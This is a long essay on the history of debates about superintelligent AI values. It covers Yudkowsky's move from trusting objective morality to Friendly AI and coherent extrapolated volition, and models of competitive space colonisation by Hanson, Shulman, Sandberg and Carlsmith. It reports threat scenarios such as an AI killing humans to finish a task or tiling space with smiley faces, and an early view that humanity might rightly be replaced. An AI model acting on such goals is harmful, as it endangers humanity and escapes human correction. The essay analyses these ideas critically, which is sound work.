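In 1996 Yudkowsky was confident that ethical Powers would not kill us. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a message he sent to the list that September, he was still sure they would be ethical but thought they might take us apart anyway, simply because efficiency required it. He was willing to accept that his only reward would be a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the entire human race. He asked whether it was so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater", and added that we might not die at all.

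Yudkowsky pointed out that all earlier generations had died and that humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years. He thought some generation would eventually have to choose between extinction and the Singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, so he saw no reason to put it off. But the fact that death is unavoidable doesn't make its timing unimportant. A doctor shouldn't neglect a sick child just because the child will eventually die. Yudkowsky also took it as a good sign that his philosophy contradicted his wishes. This is some evidence that the philosophy wasn't wishful thinking, but many unwelcome beliefs are false.

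Yudkowsky (1999) repeated the conclusion in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, where he wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". In January 1999 he also told the list that if it came down to "Us or Them", he was with Them, though he didn't expect them to treat him any better for it.

This sounds like Moravec's view that what matters in the long run is what's left over. But Yudkowsky trusted the successors because he expected them to know what was right, and he had no such faith in competition. When Bostrom suggested in early 1999 that selection might produce selfish AIs, Yudkowsky asked who would be dumb enough to create an AI that wanted to survive, reproduce and compete with its own children. Bostrom suspected that many people would, and said the mindset could evolve without anyone intending it, as long as AIs varied in heritable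 ways. Yudkowsky answered that he would have to build his own AI first, early enough that nobody could afford to let it reproduce.

In August 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he would move against AIs if he thought they would cause harm, because he served "an unspecified that-which-is-right". This left open what the good was, whereas he had earlier proposed that new ideas were the basic good. One of his hopes for it, described in *Dreams of Transcendence* (Yudkowsky, 1999), was endless growth for every human being.

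Yudkowsky and someone who held the competitive-growth view would have given an AI's designers much the same advice, since neither thought that human values needed protection. But different evidence could change their minds. Yudkowsky would lose his whole reason for trusting superintelligences if they turned out to share no idea of what is right. That discovery would not change the mind of someone who valued competitive growth, because that person favored whichever superintelligences won.

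### Must someone build the values in?

Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, was Yudkowsky's most persistent critic on this question. On 4 December 1998 he argued that we already know some moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. He thought another might be that people alive today should get the chance to survive the Singularity, and he was fairly sure we should wait a year if that would make their survival much more likely.

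Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know torture was wrong, though he was at least 90 per cent sure it was not right and would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He feared that human morality was mistaken, as people had once been mistaken about the shape of the Earth. If our survival was a moral requirement, he said, the superintelligences would be bound by the same reasoning, so we could leave the matter to them.

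People corrected their ideas about the Earth by observing it, so the comparison works only if a superintelligence also has something to observe. Yudkowsky thought it could observe objective morality, which he described in the "Us or Them" message as an unknown physical object that roughly corresponds to our goals and motivates superintelligences. By defining it this way, he assumed that the truth about morality would motivate every sufficiently intelligent mind, which Bostrom disputed.

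Bostrom explained his doubt in a passage that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted on 6 December. He noted that some very intelligent humans are very wicked. He argued that a superintelligence should be able to recognise good and bad, but that whether it acts on that knowledge depends on how much weight it gives to morality. He concluded that designers should build in strong moral drives, preferably linked to a moral system that values human survival. Yudkowsky had already conceded that if superintelligences weren't bound by morality, we would have "a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying.

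Yudkowsky's best reply was to ask what would happen if the designers got the values wrong. He challenged Bostrom to define "human". An AI with too rigid a definition might keep people alive for billions of years, forbid them to upload themselves or even to relieve their boredom, and leave them screaming. He thought that small errors in the original values would either cancel out or build on each other, and that nobody could predict which. He concluded that programmers should tell an AI to look for correct answers rather than give it a particular set. He also said it would be immoral to make sure that superintelligences were kind to humans.

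Bostrom (1998) answered the next day that a superintelligence could work out how we meant our moral terms to apply, so a rigid definition was not a great danger. The designers could also add a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule other laws by democratic decision. He would favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, "simply because we want to survive". He said the universe had enough resources to allow generosity to people who refused to upload, and that sparing them was also a kind of moral insurance in case human life turned out to have great value.

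Bostrom was more persuasive about motivation, though Yudkowsky was right that values are hard to write down. But telling an AI to seek correct answers doesn't avoid that difficulty, because someone still has to specify what makes a moral answer correct. Bostrom made much the same point the following March, when Yudkowsky said his most fundamental value was "do what is right". Bostrom thought this sounded almost like "do what is the best thing to do", which doesn't specify what is best.

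By then Yudkowsky was arguing that an AI did not need initial goals, since it could reason its way to choices without them. He thought goals were an inessential feature of human minds. Bostrom replied that intelligent behaviour is purposeful by definition. A shrewd military commander might have no emotions, but he could not plan a campaign without knowing that he wanted to defeat the enemy. Bostrom was right at least about planning. A traveller can work out which road leads to the coast by reasoning, but he needs some further reason to go there.

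Another member, den Otter, concluded instead that people should work on uploading and not create AIs that could become superintelligent. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted in February 1999, den Otter reasoned that morals are subjective and that survival comes first because everything else depends on it. Bostrom was more hopeful, and thought that with enough care we could probably avoid the mistakes that would lead AIs to exterminate us.

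### Friendly AI as a backup plan

Yudkowsky began to change his mind in 2000, when he realized that it mattered what an AI would do if life had no meaning. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008), it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to be killed by an AI even then. Under his theory, ignoring them would not be wrong. But they would have a reason to oppose his project, and he had believed that nobody had a legitimate conflict of interest over the Singularity. He thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was funding the new Singularity Institute and would probably rather live. So he started working out how to give an AI a backup morality, in case superintelligences did not find one on their own.

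By late October 2000 Yudkowsky had given a talk on Friendly AI, with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in the audience. Minsky suggested that an AI asked to prove the Goldbach conjecture, a statement about prime numbers, might kill us all to stop us from interfering. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that Minsky hadn't made much progress on the problem. Four years later, Yudkowsky's own examples of how AI could go wrong were much like Minsky's.

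On 16 January 2001 Yudkowsky told the list that he had moved his "default assumption" from objective morality to Friendly AI. He now accepted that a friendly superintelligence might take extra effort to create, which he had once denied. He also now thought individuals would be able to opt out of the Singularity. He said he had believed since the first day he heard the word "Singularity" that there was no conflict of interest between it and humanity, and that one of the main moral reasons for it was to stop the 150,000 deaths that occur every day. But in December 1998 he had told Bostrom that he didn't morally care when the Singularity happened, as long as it came within the next thousand years or so. He was in a hurry then mainly because humanity might wipe itself out first.

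In June 2001, the institute published Yudkowsky's first long treatment of the subject. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, by AI systems that make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including systems far more advanced than that. Designers could not rely on keeping such a system stupid or misinformed, because this safeguard would fail once the system improved itself.

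Yudkowsky still hoped that the AI would be wiser than its makers. In one example, two political parties fight over which side of the road people should drive on, although both ultimately want fewer accidents. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would pick whichever side was safer. A "truly perfect" one would do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was. If somebody later wrote a better book based on a different philosophy, the AI would redesign itself to match. But it would also keep the commonsense parts of friendliness, "such as not killing off humans", which he had not insisted on in 1998.

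In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that in 2001 he still thought of Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life was meaningless, and had not yet admitted any important mistake. He had given up his 1999 idea of a vast open-source project to build any superintelligence that worked, but he still wanted to start programming as soon as the institute had the money. He later thought that changing his mind gradually had made things worse, because each small concession let him repair his old plans when he should have started again.

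### The step he gave up

Yudkowsky lost the rest of his trust when he came to see intelligence differently. He had been comparing human thought with natural selection, which can produce complicated designs without thinking. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he was also writing a story about an imaginary physical effect that forced certain outcomes to occur without thinking or evolving. He realised that all three push the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process. A mind of this kind needs a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a utility function, which scores the outcomes. The same machinery will pursue different outcomes if it is given a different utility function, and nothing in the machinery makes one outcome a more natural goal than another.

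He then re-examined the goal system he had designed in 1997, which would have sought the means to achieve whatever the meaning of life turned out to be. He concluded that, as far as the design made sense at all, it would have wiped out humanity and filled the reachable universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. An AI that never discovered its purpose would do nothing but collect resources for it.

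In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates this realisation to late 2002 and says he then decided he was not ready to write any code. He warns elsewhere that he is unsure of the order of these events, and even of the years. His messages from 1996 to 2001 are therefore better evidence of what he believed at the time, and his 2008 essays are mainly useful for their explanation of what he had got wrong.

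Yudkowsky traces his error to an unstated assumption that an argument able to compel any mind would be the same thing as what humans mean by "right". This assumption contains two mistakes. The first is to suppose that such an argument exists. A mind that scores outcomes only by the number of paperclips would not be moved by a proof that kindness is good, even if it could follow every step. The second is to suppose that compelling every mind would make the argument's conclusion right. If some string of symbols made every possible mind want to stack chairs, few of us would conclude that stacking chairs was the meaning of life.

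This undermines the 1996 argument's claim that a greater mind will act on the right goal once it finds it, and therefore the advice to leave that mind unconstrained. Objective moral truths might still exist, but a superintelligence could know all of them and ignore them, a possibility Bostrom had raised in 1998.

In a comment on the 2008 essay, a reader called Roko objected that not every mind has a utility function, and that nobody had shown that self-modifying minds tend to acquire one. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not neatly maximise a utility function. But the case against his old plan still holds if people could build even one kind of superintelligence that did not care what was right, because then nobody could safely build one at random and trust it to be good.

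In December 2004 Yudkowsky gave a more personal explanation of the mistake. When he was young, his parents and other people kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false for humans, and arguing against it primed him to make the opposite mistake about AIs, assuming that intelligence would make them moral. Greater understanding often makes people kinder, but they usually have some concern for others to begin with, and an AI might have none.

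### Carrying values forward without freezing them

Yudkowsky now agreed with Bostrom that someone had to build the values in, but he still worried that the builders would choose badly. He wanted a way to pass the choice back to humanity. According to an SL4 message of June 2002, the 2001 design's core instruction to the machine was to be the AI that the best possible programmer would have built. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we wish to be, and had developed further together.

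Yudkowsky illustrated "volition" with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B. In a harder example, Fred has decided to murder Steve. Fred believes his motive is to protect others, but it is really hatred, which he thinks is never a good reason to kill. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. He distinguished "human", what we are, from "humane", what we, being human, wish we were.

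A list of principles could not do this job. Yudkowsky imagined human desires as a sum of a few hundred parts. If programmers transferred only the first ten, the AI would ignore the rest and might, for example, keep people safe by taking away their freedom. He returned to this danger in a later essay, "Value is Fragile". Even a complete list would preserve the moral errors of its time. Yudkowsky pointed out that many people could still remember when black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and expected later generations to be appalled by some things that seem normal now.

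For this reason he called extrapolated volition an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that people could replace. The AI would work out what humanity would want it to become and rewrite itself to match, or shut down if people would want that. If it could predict that we would later regret some rule, it would change the rule immediately. Yudkowsky also kept a weaker form of his old hope. If there is a moral argument that every open-minded human would have to accept, even if not every possible mind would, the extrapolation should find it, although he thought this unlikely.

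People's wishes might not agree even after all this reflection. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI should act only where they agree, and that it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot grasp. That might justify protecting today's cheesecakes, but not filling people's lives with them. Even before publishing the essay, he worried that rules like these would make the starting procedure too hard to replace, and he said he might abandon the whole proposal in 2005.

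The programmers would also keep some power over the outcome. Yudkowsky admitted that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different futures, each approved by the people extrapolated under that definition. For instance, one team might take "knew more" to mean hearing the best arguments on every side, and another might take it to mean having true beliefs. Asking the extrapolated people which definition they prefer doesn't fully solve this, because the programmers need a definition before they can extrapolate anyone.

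The proposal would block one kind of selection effect because it starts from the wishes of people already alive. The colonists who cared nothing for music could not gain more say by having more children later, unless today's people would approve of that on reflection. But when people grow up together, ideas also compete for their attention, and the catchiest can spread without being the best. Yudkowsky suggested that our volition might exclude some of that competition. He did not want the AI to search for the most appealing trash-talk television show and treat the result as moral progress. The procedure must therefore distinguish people who have been persuaded from people who have merely been captivated, and the essay does not explain how.

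Yudkowsky thought it was harder to design an AI that would reliably aim at anything good than to choose what it should aim at. An AI that learned to make humans smile, for example, might cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces. A careful team would also have to finish before anyone else built a self-improving AI without solving this problem, and he warned that faster computers kept making such an AI easier to build without helping the careful team at all.

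## Must those who keep other aims lose to those who only expand?

Yudkowsky feared that a careful team would lose the race to build AI to a careless one. Whole populations could lose in much the same way, only more slowly. Suppose two groups start out equal. One grows by 5 per cent each period. The other spends a little more on music and holidays, and grows by 4 per cent. After *t* periods, the slower group's share of the total is:

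1 / (1 + (1.05 / 1.04)^*t*)

The slower group's share falls from 50 per cent to about 28 per cent after 100 periods, and to under 1 per cent after 500. Yet nobody has taken anything from the group, and it never stops growing. It is about 50 times its original size after 100 periods and more than 300 million times after 500.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted". Bostrom worried that what he called eudaemonic agents, who keep consciousness and activities enjoyed for their own sake, could be outcompeted by rivals who give up one or both to become more efficient. In the first sense, the rivals gradually acquire everything the eudaemonic agents own, and the eudaemonic agents die out. In the second, the eudaemonic agents survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up an ever smaller fraction of the population and control an ever smaller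 fraction of the wealth. The slower group in the example is losing only in the second sense.

Hunter-gatherers mostly lost to farmers. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how this probably happened. Farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers, so most people would probably have refused the change if they had been given the choice.

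Bostrom thought that losing in the second sense would also be a disaster, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that the eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. That follows if a thousand flourishing planets are a thousand times as good as one. Someone satisfied with a single flourishing planet has much less to regret, as long as the planet is safe. Bostrom doubted that it would be, because the eudaemonic agents might not be able to stop much larger neighbours from taking their property.

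The arithmetic also assumes that there is always more room. Suppose that space runs out once the two groups together have grown a thousandfold, which takes about 150 periods. The slower group then still has 19 per cent, and it keeps that share permanently if growth stops and everyone respects property. Bostrom pointed out that settlers could not escape such limits even by spreading in all directions at the speed of light, because the resources within their reach would grow only as a power of the time elapsed, while an unchecked population grows exponentially and would soon outgrow them. Unclaimed territory would then be scarce, and a group's share would depend on how quickly it reached new places.

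### Hanson's race between the stars

Hanson had analysed such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), six years before Bostrom's essay. Astronomers who looked for aliens had mostly guessed at how advanced societies behave. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for instance, argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves, which leaves the galaxy to peaceful ones. Hanson wanted to predict how colonists would behave without guessing what they value. He took the idea from Carl Feynman's remark that a selection effect might eventually determine how colonists behave at a frontier.

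In Hanson's model, space is almost empty apart from scattered "oases", such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches seeds of its own towards more distant oases. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so each one belongs to whoever gets there first. At the very front of the expansion almost every oasis ahead is empty, and a seed that survives the flight will find a home. The colonists who stay at the front are those whose strategy solves this problem:

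maximise *x*/*T*, subject to *G*(*x*, *T*; *v*, *h*) ≥ 1

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | the distance a seed travels from launch to landing |
| *T* | the time from one landing to the next, including the stay at the oasis and the flight |
| *v* | the seed's speed in flight |
| *h* | the seed's hardness, or how well it withstands hazards such as dust and cosmic rays |
| *G* | the average number of living seeds that one colony delivers to a distance *x* away, a time *T* after its own founding |

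The ratio *x*/*T* is therefore the average speed at which a line of descendants moves outwards, counting stops. The condition on *G* says that each colony must on average replace itself, since otherwise the line dies out. Hanson calculated *G* as follows:

*G* = *R*(*T* − *x*/*v*) / [*C*(*v*, *h*) × *A*(*b*(*v*, *h*)*x*)]

Here *T* − *x*/*v* is the time the colony spends at its oasis, and *R* is the resources it has accumulated by then, minus those used for launch equipment. Each seed requires *C* of these resources, so the colony can launch *R*/*C* seeds. *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive on average, and *b* controls how quickly hazards destroy seeds along the way.

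Suppose each colony grows for 30 years and then launches 1,000 seeds at half the speed of light towards stars ten light-years away. The flight takes 20 years, so the line advances ten light-years every 50 years, or at a fifth of the speed of light. If one seed in 500 survives, *G* is 2 and the number of colonies doubles every generation. Now suppose some colonists launch after 25 years, when they have made only 500 seeds. Their *G* is 1, so their numbers stay level, but they advance ten light-years every 45 years. After 9,000 years they are 2,000 light-years from home and the slower line is 1,800, so they get first choice of every oasis.

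Colonists can give up some spare growth for speed whenever *G* is above 1. At a stable front, they have no spare growth left. However many seeds a colony launches, on average only one survives to found another colony, and deaths between oases cancel all the growth at the oases.

Colonists would also spend enormous resources on sturdier seeds. If the danger is constant along the route and only one plain seed in a trillion survives, halving the danger raises the odds to one in a million. A colony would then be willing to spend up to a million times as much on each seed.

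### What the model needs, and what it leaves behind

Hanson assumed that colonists' values vary or mutate enough for some of them to try the fastest strategy, and that colonies are free to act on their values. He also assumed that technology has stopped improving, that oases are all much alike, and that the wave of colonization travels long enough for selection to take effect before it meets a wave from elsewhere. Only a few colonists need to start out wanting speed above everything. If their descendants inherit that preference, they will be the only ones left at the front after enough generations.

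Most of the settled universe, however, would eventually lie far behind the front, so its total value depends mainly on what happens in that region. In 1998 Hanson expected colonists who had fallen behind to keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry to catch up. He compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists in such a rush would have no time for projects that bring benefits slowly, such as collecting most of a star's light. A wave of colonists might therefore have already passed by and left all the unused starlight and matter that astronomers see.

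Those leftovers could give slower settlers a second chance. Hanson noted that a slower wave might follow the first and use what it had left, and he called this perhaps the most serious omission in his analysis. He calculated that a second wave from the same origin, moving at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would cover about half its volume (0.79 cubed is 0.49). If most of the usable energy in a region comes from slow sources like starlight, the slower settlers could get more of it than the first wave did in every place they reach.

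In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson revised his picture of the regions behind the front. If launching seeds leaves a little of a colony's capital unused, a few colonists can give up the race and stay. He thought this would change those regions from dead and empty to lively and full. A few inhabited oases would be enough, because their settlers could soon repopulate the surrounding area. Selection would work only weakly against leaving settlers behind, because doing so would put a colony at a tiny disadvantage. The character of most of the settled universe would therefore depend, fairly arbitrarily, on which front-line colonists happened to leave settlers behind and what those settlers wanted.

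This point weakens the case that only pure expanders will end up colonizing the stars, and Hanson made it while keeping the rest of his model. He was also modest about his forecast, giving at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. He said he was neither praising this future nor warning against it, and that the frontier colonists might still find value, nobility and happiness in their hard lives.

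### Could the colonists police each other?

When Hanson announced his paper on the Extropians list on 17 March 1998, Wei Dai asked what would happen if somebody did enforce property rights. Hanson thought the hard part was catching violators, because everyone at the front already moves at the fastest speed they can sustain. Dai suggested that other colonists in the same area could act as enforcers, and that they could also treat all of a violator's descendants as outlaws and attack them wherever they met.

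Hanson answered on 23 March that property rights, if they had any effect, would slow the wave, so anyone who got ahead of it would be hard to catch. The effort needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Colonists would have to outlaw every probe without proof of its ancestry, and violators who stayed ahead of the law-abiding might not care about the stigma.

Dai also suggested that if colonists across a large region shared a common ancestry, violations might occur only at its borders. Hanson agreed that this could help within a region, but said the colonists in each region would still fear falling behind their neighbours. Dai replied that the pressure would then apply only at the borders, where each region would concentrate its resources, and the interiors might stay relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that they would stay so for long, but said somebody would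 have to work out a model to see, which neither of them did in the exchange. Hanson was persuasive about the difficulty of catching a runaway, but Dai's argument about borders leaves open how much of the total resources the race would consume.

They also discussed perfect property rights. Dai thought these would let people divide up the universe before anyone left home, and each colonist could then settle their own portion however they liked. Hanson replied that behaviour would then depend on what the colonists valued, which he was not sure how to predict. He liked the case without property rights because he could work out the outcome from selection alone. That is a good reason for a theorist to start with that case, but it does not make a future without property rights more likely.

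### The patient Eudaimonians

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that people who care about more than speed need not fall behind in Hanson's race. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to spread at about the same time through an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and their existence contains far less welfare, or more misery than happiness. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to be almost exactly as competitive, because they could copy the Locusts' methods until they reached the most distant galaxies they could, and only then use their resources to create good lives.

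Under this plan, the Eudaimonians' probes have to carry only one thing more than the Locusts' probes, an instruction to start producing welfare later. A probe that can cross space and build an industry already needs a vast store of software and technical knowledge. Shulman guessed that the instruction might add a billionth to this store and slow the probe by perhaps a trillionth, since data is only a small part of a probe's mass. While the Locusts travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99. In the example of the two growing groups, a gap of a trillionth would take almost a trillion periods to have the effect that a gap of one percentage point had in 100.

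A deficit of 0.01 light-years still means arriving almost four days late, and in Hanson's model the first seed to land takes everything. If the Locusts' probes always arrived exactly on schedule, the Eudaimonians would lose every contested star. Shulman answered that chance would matter far more than such a small delay. Stars are unevenly spaced, and probes run into debris and supernovas, so the two sides would win about equally often.

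He also pointed out that the race has an end, because the expansion of our universe carries distant galaxies away and probes can reach only those within some billions of light-years. In an endless universe, any handicap would eventually be decisive. If the two civilisations started ten light-years apart, then after a trillion trillion light-years the slower one would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded it long before. Burning resources for speed also becomes less worthwhile as the universe fills up, because fewer places are left to win, and the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the resources of the last ones at all.

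Hanson largely agreed in a comment. He said a group that controlled much of the early frontier could end up controlling much of whatever remained unburned. To do so, it would first have to compete as hard as everyone else and use its oases only after they had fallen too far behind the frontier to matter. He thought this would take a great deal of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming patience into a probe is easier than finding a patient human.

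### Mutation, defence and the price of speed

A probe also has to stay patient for billions of years. Shulman noted that computers can compare redundant copies of a file and correct errors, which makes accidental mutation far rarer than in living things. Bostrom had said much the same in 2004, but added that new kinds of agent can arise without copying errors, because minds can change as they learn, mature, acquire new abilities or exchange parts. To prevent all such changes, a society might have to ban experiment and become completely static, which he thought undesirable in itself. One of his suggestions was that an agent could appoint a trusted copy of itself with the power to reverse any change the original would not have approved.

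Error correction therefore answers only half of the objection. A probe with a fixed program may keep its purpose but cope badly with surprises, while one clever enough to outwit the Locusts might come to think like them, especially after a billion years of behaving as they do.

Another critic of Shulman's argument objected that if settlers can't protect an oasis without using much of their resources, they may have to put everything into weapons, and the good lives would never begin. Shulman thought the enormous distances would help them defend it. He added that even if the threat of attack ruled out very slow plans, such as waiting trillions of years for the universe to cool so that computers could run more efficiently, settlers could still use their resources quickly. The critic also asked whether the probes themselves might suffer. If every probe that runs out of energy feels as though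 it is starving, the race could contain more misery than the later happiness makes up for. This worry is more serious on Hanson's front, where all but one of each colony's seeds die. Shulman replied that probes consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for thought, and that settled worlds would contain far more minds.

How much the race consumes depends partly on physics. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) considered a civilisation that can turn matter into energy perfectly. If it makes a fraction *f* of its resources into probes and uses the rest to propel them, the probes travel at √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. With *f* at 60 per cent, they reach 80 per cent of the speed of light. Cutting *f* to 10 per cent leaves a sixth as many probes and raises their speed only to 99.5 per cent. Collisions with dust and gas limit fast probes further. Sandberg concluded that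 settlers would use only a very small part of the reachable resources for speed.

Sandberg and Hanson disagree partly about how far a probe can go in one flight. Hanson assumed that no seed could reliably travel a million light-years in a single voyage, so the front moves in short hops and selection acts over a great many generations. Sandberg assumed that probes can fly straight to distant galaxies. If he is right, settlement takes few generations, selection has less opportunity to replace the original settlers' values, and the wildfire Hanson described mostly doesn't happen.

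Sandberg found other ways to lose, however. When two groups set out from the same place at the same time, the one with more resources can send equally heavy probes to all the same targets at higher speed, and so take everything. For the Eudaimonians, starting with half as much as the Locusts would be a far worse handicap than carrying an extra instruction. The speed advantage disappears once both sides reach the highest speed a probe can survive. They might then launch huge numbers of probes, each with a small chance of success, which can use up any amount of resources. He also warned that settlers far apart can no longer enforce agreements, so bad rules at the start could cause enormous waste later.

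### When a rival wants the burning itself

In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk called *Can Goodness Compete?* He was sure that human workers could not compete with advanced AI in the long run, but he thought human values still might. Parents who hire a security guard can protect the children they love without being good fighters. People could likewise have AI systems compete on their behalf and spend the proceeds on what they care about. Carlsmith assumed for the sake of argument that this works, and asked whether good values would still be at a disadvantage.

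He separated two problems that he thought people often confuse. One is a race, such as an arms race, that leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative, so everyone has a reason to agree to stop. The other arises when someone's values make them less competitive, and it remains even when agreements are easy. Anyone who denies that good values carry such a handicap accepts what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, which says that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy their rivals use and differ only in what they finally do with the resources they gain. Shulman's Eudaimonians rely on this assumption.

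Carlsmith thought Locusts might be an exception. Someone who wants to fill the universe with paperclips still needs matter at the end, so they have as much reason as anyone to avoid waste. Locusts, as he described them, want to burn resources as fast as they can for its own sake. They would burn a whole galaxy to get to the next one 1 per cent faster, so nobody can bargain with them by offering to save the galaxy.

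In a simple contest that shows the difference, two groups each own 100 units of resources in one galaxy and compete for another galaxy that contains 200. They divide the new galaxy in proportion to the resources each burns to reach it.

- If they agree not to race and share the new galaxy equally, each ends up with 200 units.
- If they race, and both want to keep as much as possible, each does best to burn 50. Each finishes with 150.
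- If one group consists of Locusts who burn all 100, the other group does best to burn about 41. It finishes with about 117 units and the Locusts with about 141.

In the last case the patient group has fallen behind, and it will start the next race with less. It could keep up by burning all 100 units as well, but then it would finish with only 100. Under Shulman's plan it would match the Locusts as long as there were more galaxies to win, and hold back only at the last one. That preserves its share, but by then the two groups have burned every other galaxy, so the patient group has still lost most of what it hoped to enjoy. All this assumes that a group wins more by burning more, and Sandberg's calculations cast doubt on that.

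Good values may also be a handicap against rivals much more ordinary than Locusts. Carlsmith mentioned people who refuse to lie or steal, or who must protect frail human bodies. Others might reject a winning strategy because it involves suffering, or lose time by stopping to reflect. Some rivals might not care what their successors value, and so spend no effort on preventing value drift. He admitted that the argument from Locusts was slightly unfair, because he had chosen the most awkward opponent from all possible value systems, and actual competition may never produce it. Still, he saw a steady pressure towards Locust-like values, since agents who come to love power and growth for their own sake may do better than those who only find them useful.

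He also doubted that competitiveness is a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses on land. If strategies can beat each other in a circle, no single type has to win everywhere, and comparing two fixed growth rates makes the outcome look more certain than it is.

A world that the Locusts had won might contain some good things. Carlsmith noted that they would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and cooperate, and that consciousness may come with any mind capable of modelling itself. He had less hope for pleasure, and he pointed out that people who cooperate because it benefits them are not usually kind to the weak. When an audience member suggested that markets reward goodness, he answered that markets serve those who can pay, so if unconscious machines owned nearly everything, an efficient market would supply what those machines wanted.

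Carlsmith concluded that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least by Locust-like agents, although he found the power needed to impose it frightening. Readers of his *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* disagreed about how much is at stake. One put the chance that defence in space takes far fewer resources than attack at about 80 per cent. In that case, whoever reaches a star first can hold it with few resources, and leaving the Locusts alone would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. This reader conceded that the most efficient structures in space might be too big and slow to dodge attacks, so that settlers could not safely use them.

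Defence that takes few resources would not help against a weapon that destroys everything. One such weapon raised in the discussion was vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would spread outwards and destroy whatever it reached. The reader who was optimistic about defence put the chance that somebody could trigger it at around 40 per cent. If it can be triggered, a small group with nothing to lose could ruin the plans of a patient majority.

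People who keep other aims therefore have good prospects if they begin with a fair share of the resources, probes can make long jumps, settlers can defend what they reach, and those other aims survive billions of years of learning. If the race proceeds in short hops through territory that nobody can defend, and the prize goes to whoever burns the most resources, Hanson's selection effect has time to work and the pure expanders probably win. A fair starting share is the only condition that people could do much to bring about. The others depend mostly on physics and engineering that nobody yet knows.

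Agreement or government could also stop the race. Assadi lists three things that might let people ignore competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If competition will decide the future when all three are missing, the chance that it does is at least the chance that they are all missing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a world government never appears, a 50% chance that strong coordination fails without one, and a 50% chance that defenders lack a strong advantage if both are missing. The chance that competition decides the future is then at least one in eight.

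None of these arrangements would bind a civilisation that started somewhere else. A questioner at Carlsmith's talk asked whether people who had restrained competition at home would lose to alien Locusts. Carlsmith agreed that they would lose, or get caught in a wasteful arms race, if they met a fully grown civilisation of this kind. But he suspected that life is extremely rare and that there may be nobody else within reach.

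## Should competition be governed, or left to shape our descendants' values?

If competition might eliminate what people care about, they could try to bring it under a common authority, or they could let it continue and accept that their descendants will want different things. Bostrom argued for control in his 2004 essay on human evolution. Hanson, whose model of a race to colonize the stars was the source of one of Bostrom's worries, thinks control would probably be more dangerous than competition.

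### Does a good record promise a good future?

Bostrom gave two reasons why past progress should not make anyone confident that evolution will keep leading somewhere good. He called that confident view Panglossian, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. The view rests on how well evolution has done so far. Simple things that copied themselves gave rise to animals with minds, language and reason, and in the last few centuries technology and culture have given billions of people longer and richer lives. Bostrom agreed that this was progress.

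One is that we would see a good record whether or not life usually does well. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life begins, it dies out before anyone evolves who can wonder about it. Everyone who does wonder lives on one of the other planets and looks back on unbroken success. They would see the same thing if life nearly always flourished, so they can't tell from their record whether it usually does. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and some hold that existing is itself evidence that life tends to do well.

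Even if they are right, a process that reliably produced minds like ours could later replace those minds. Bostrom cared more about this objection. He set aside sudden disasters and futures in which life becomes simpler, and asked whether complexity could keep increasing while everything we value disappeared.

### Work without workers, and workers without play

In his first scenario, people become uploads and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to separate a mind into modules and connect those from different minds. An upload can rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts, and later others to handle its conversations and even decide how it should live. Each step saves money. Uploads who prefer to think for themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans, and they gradually lose out to those who don't. Eventually the economy may consist of extremely capable systems,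 none of them conscious.

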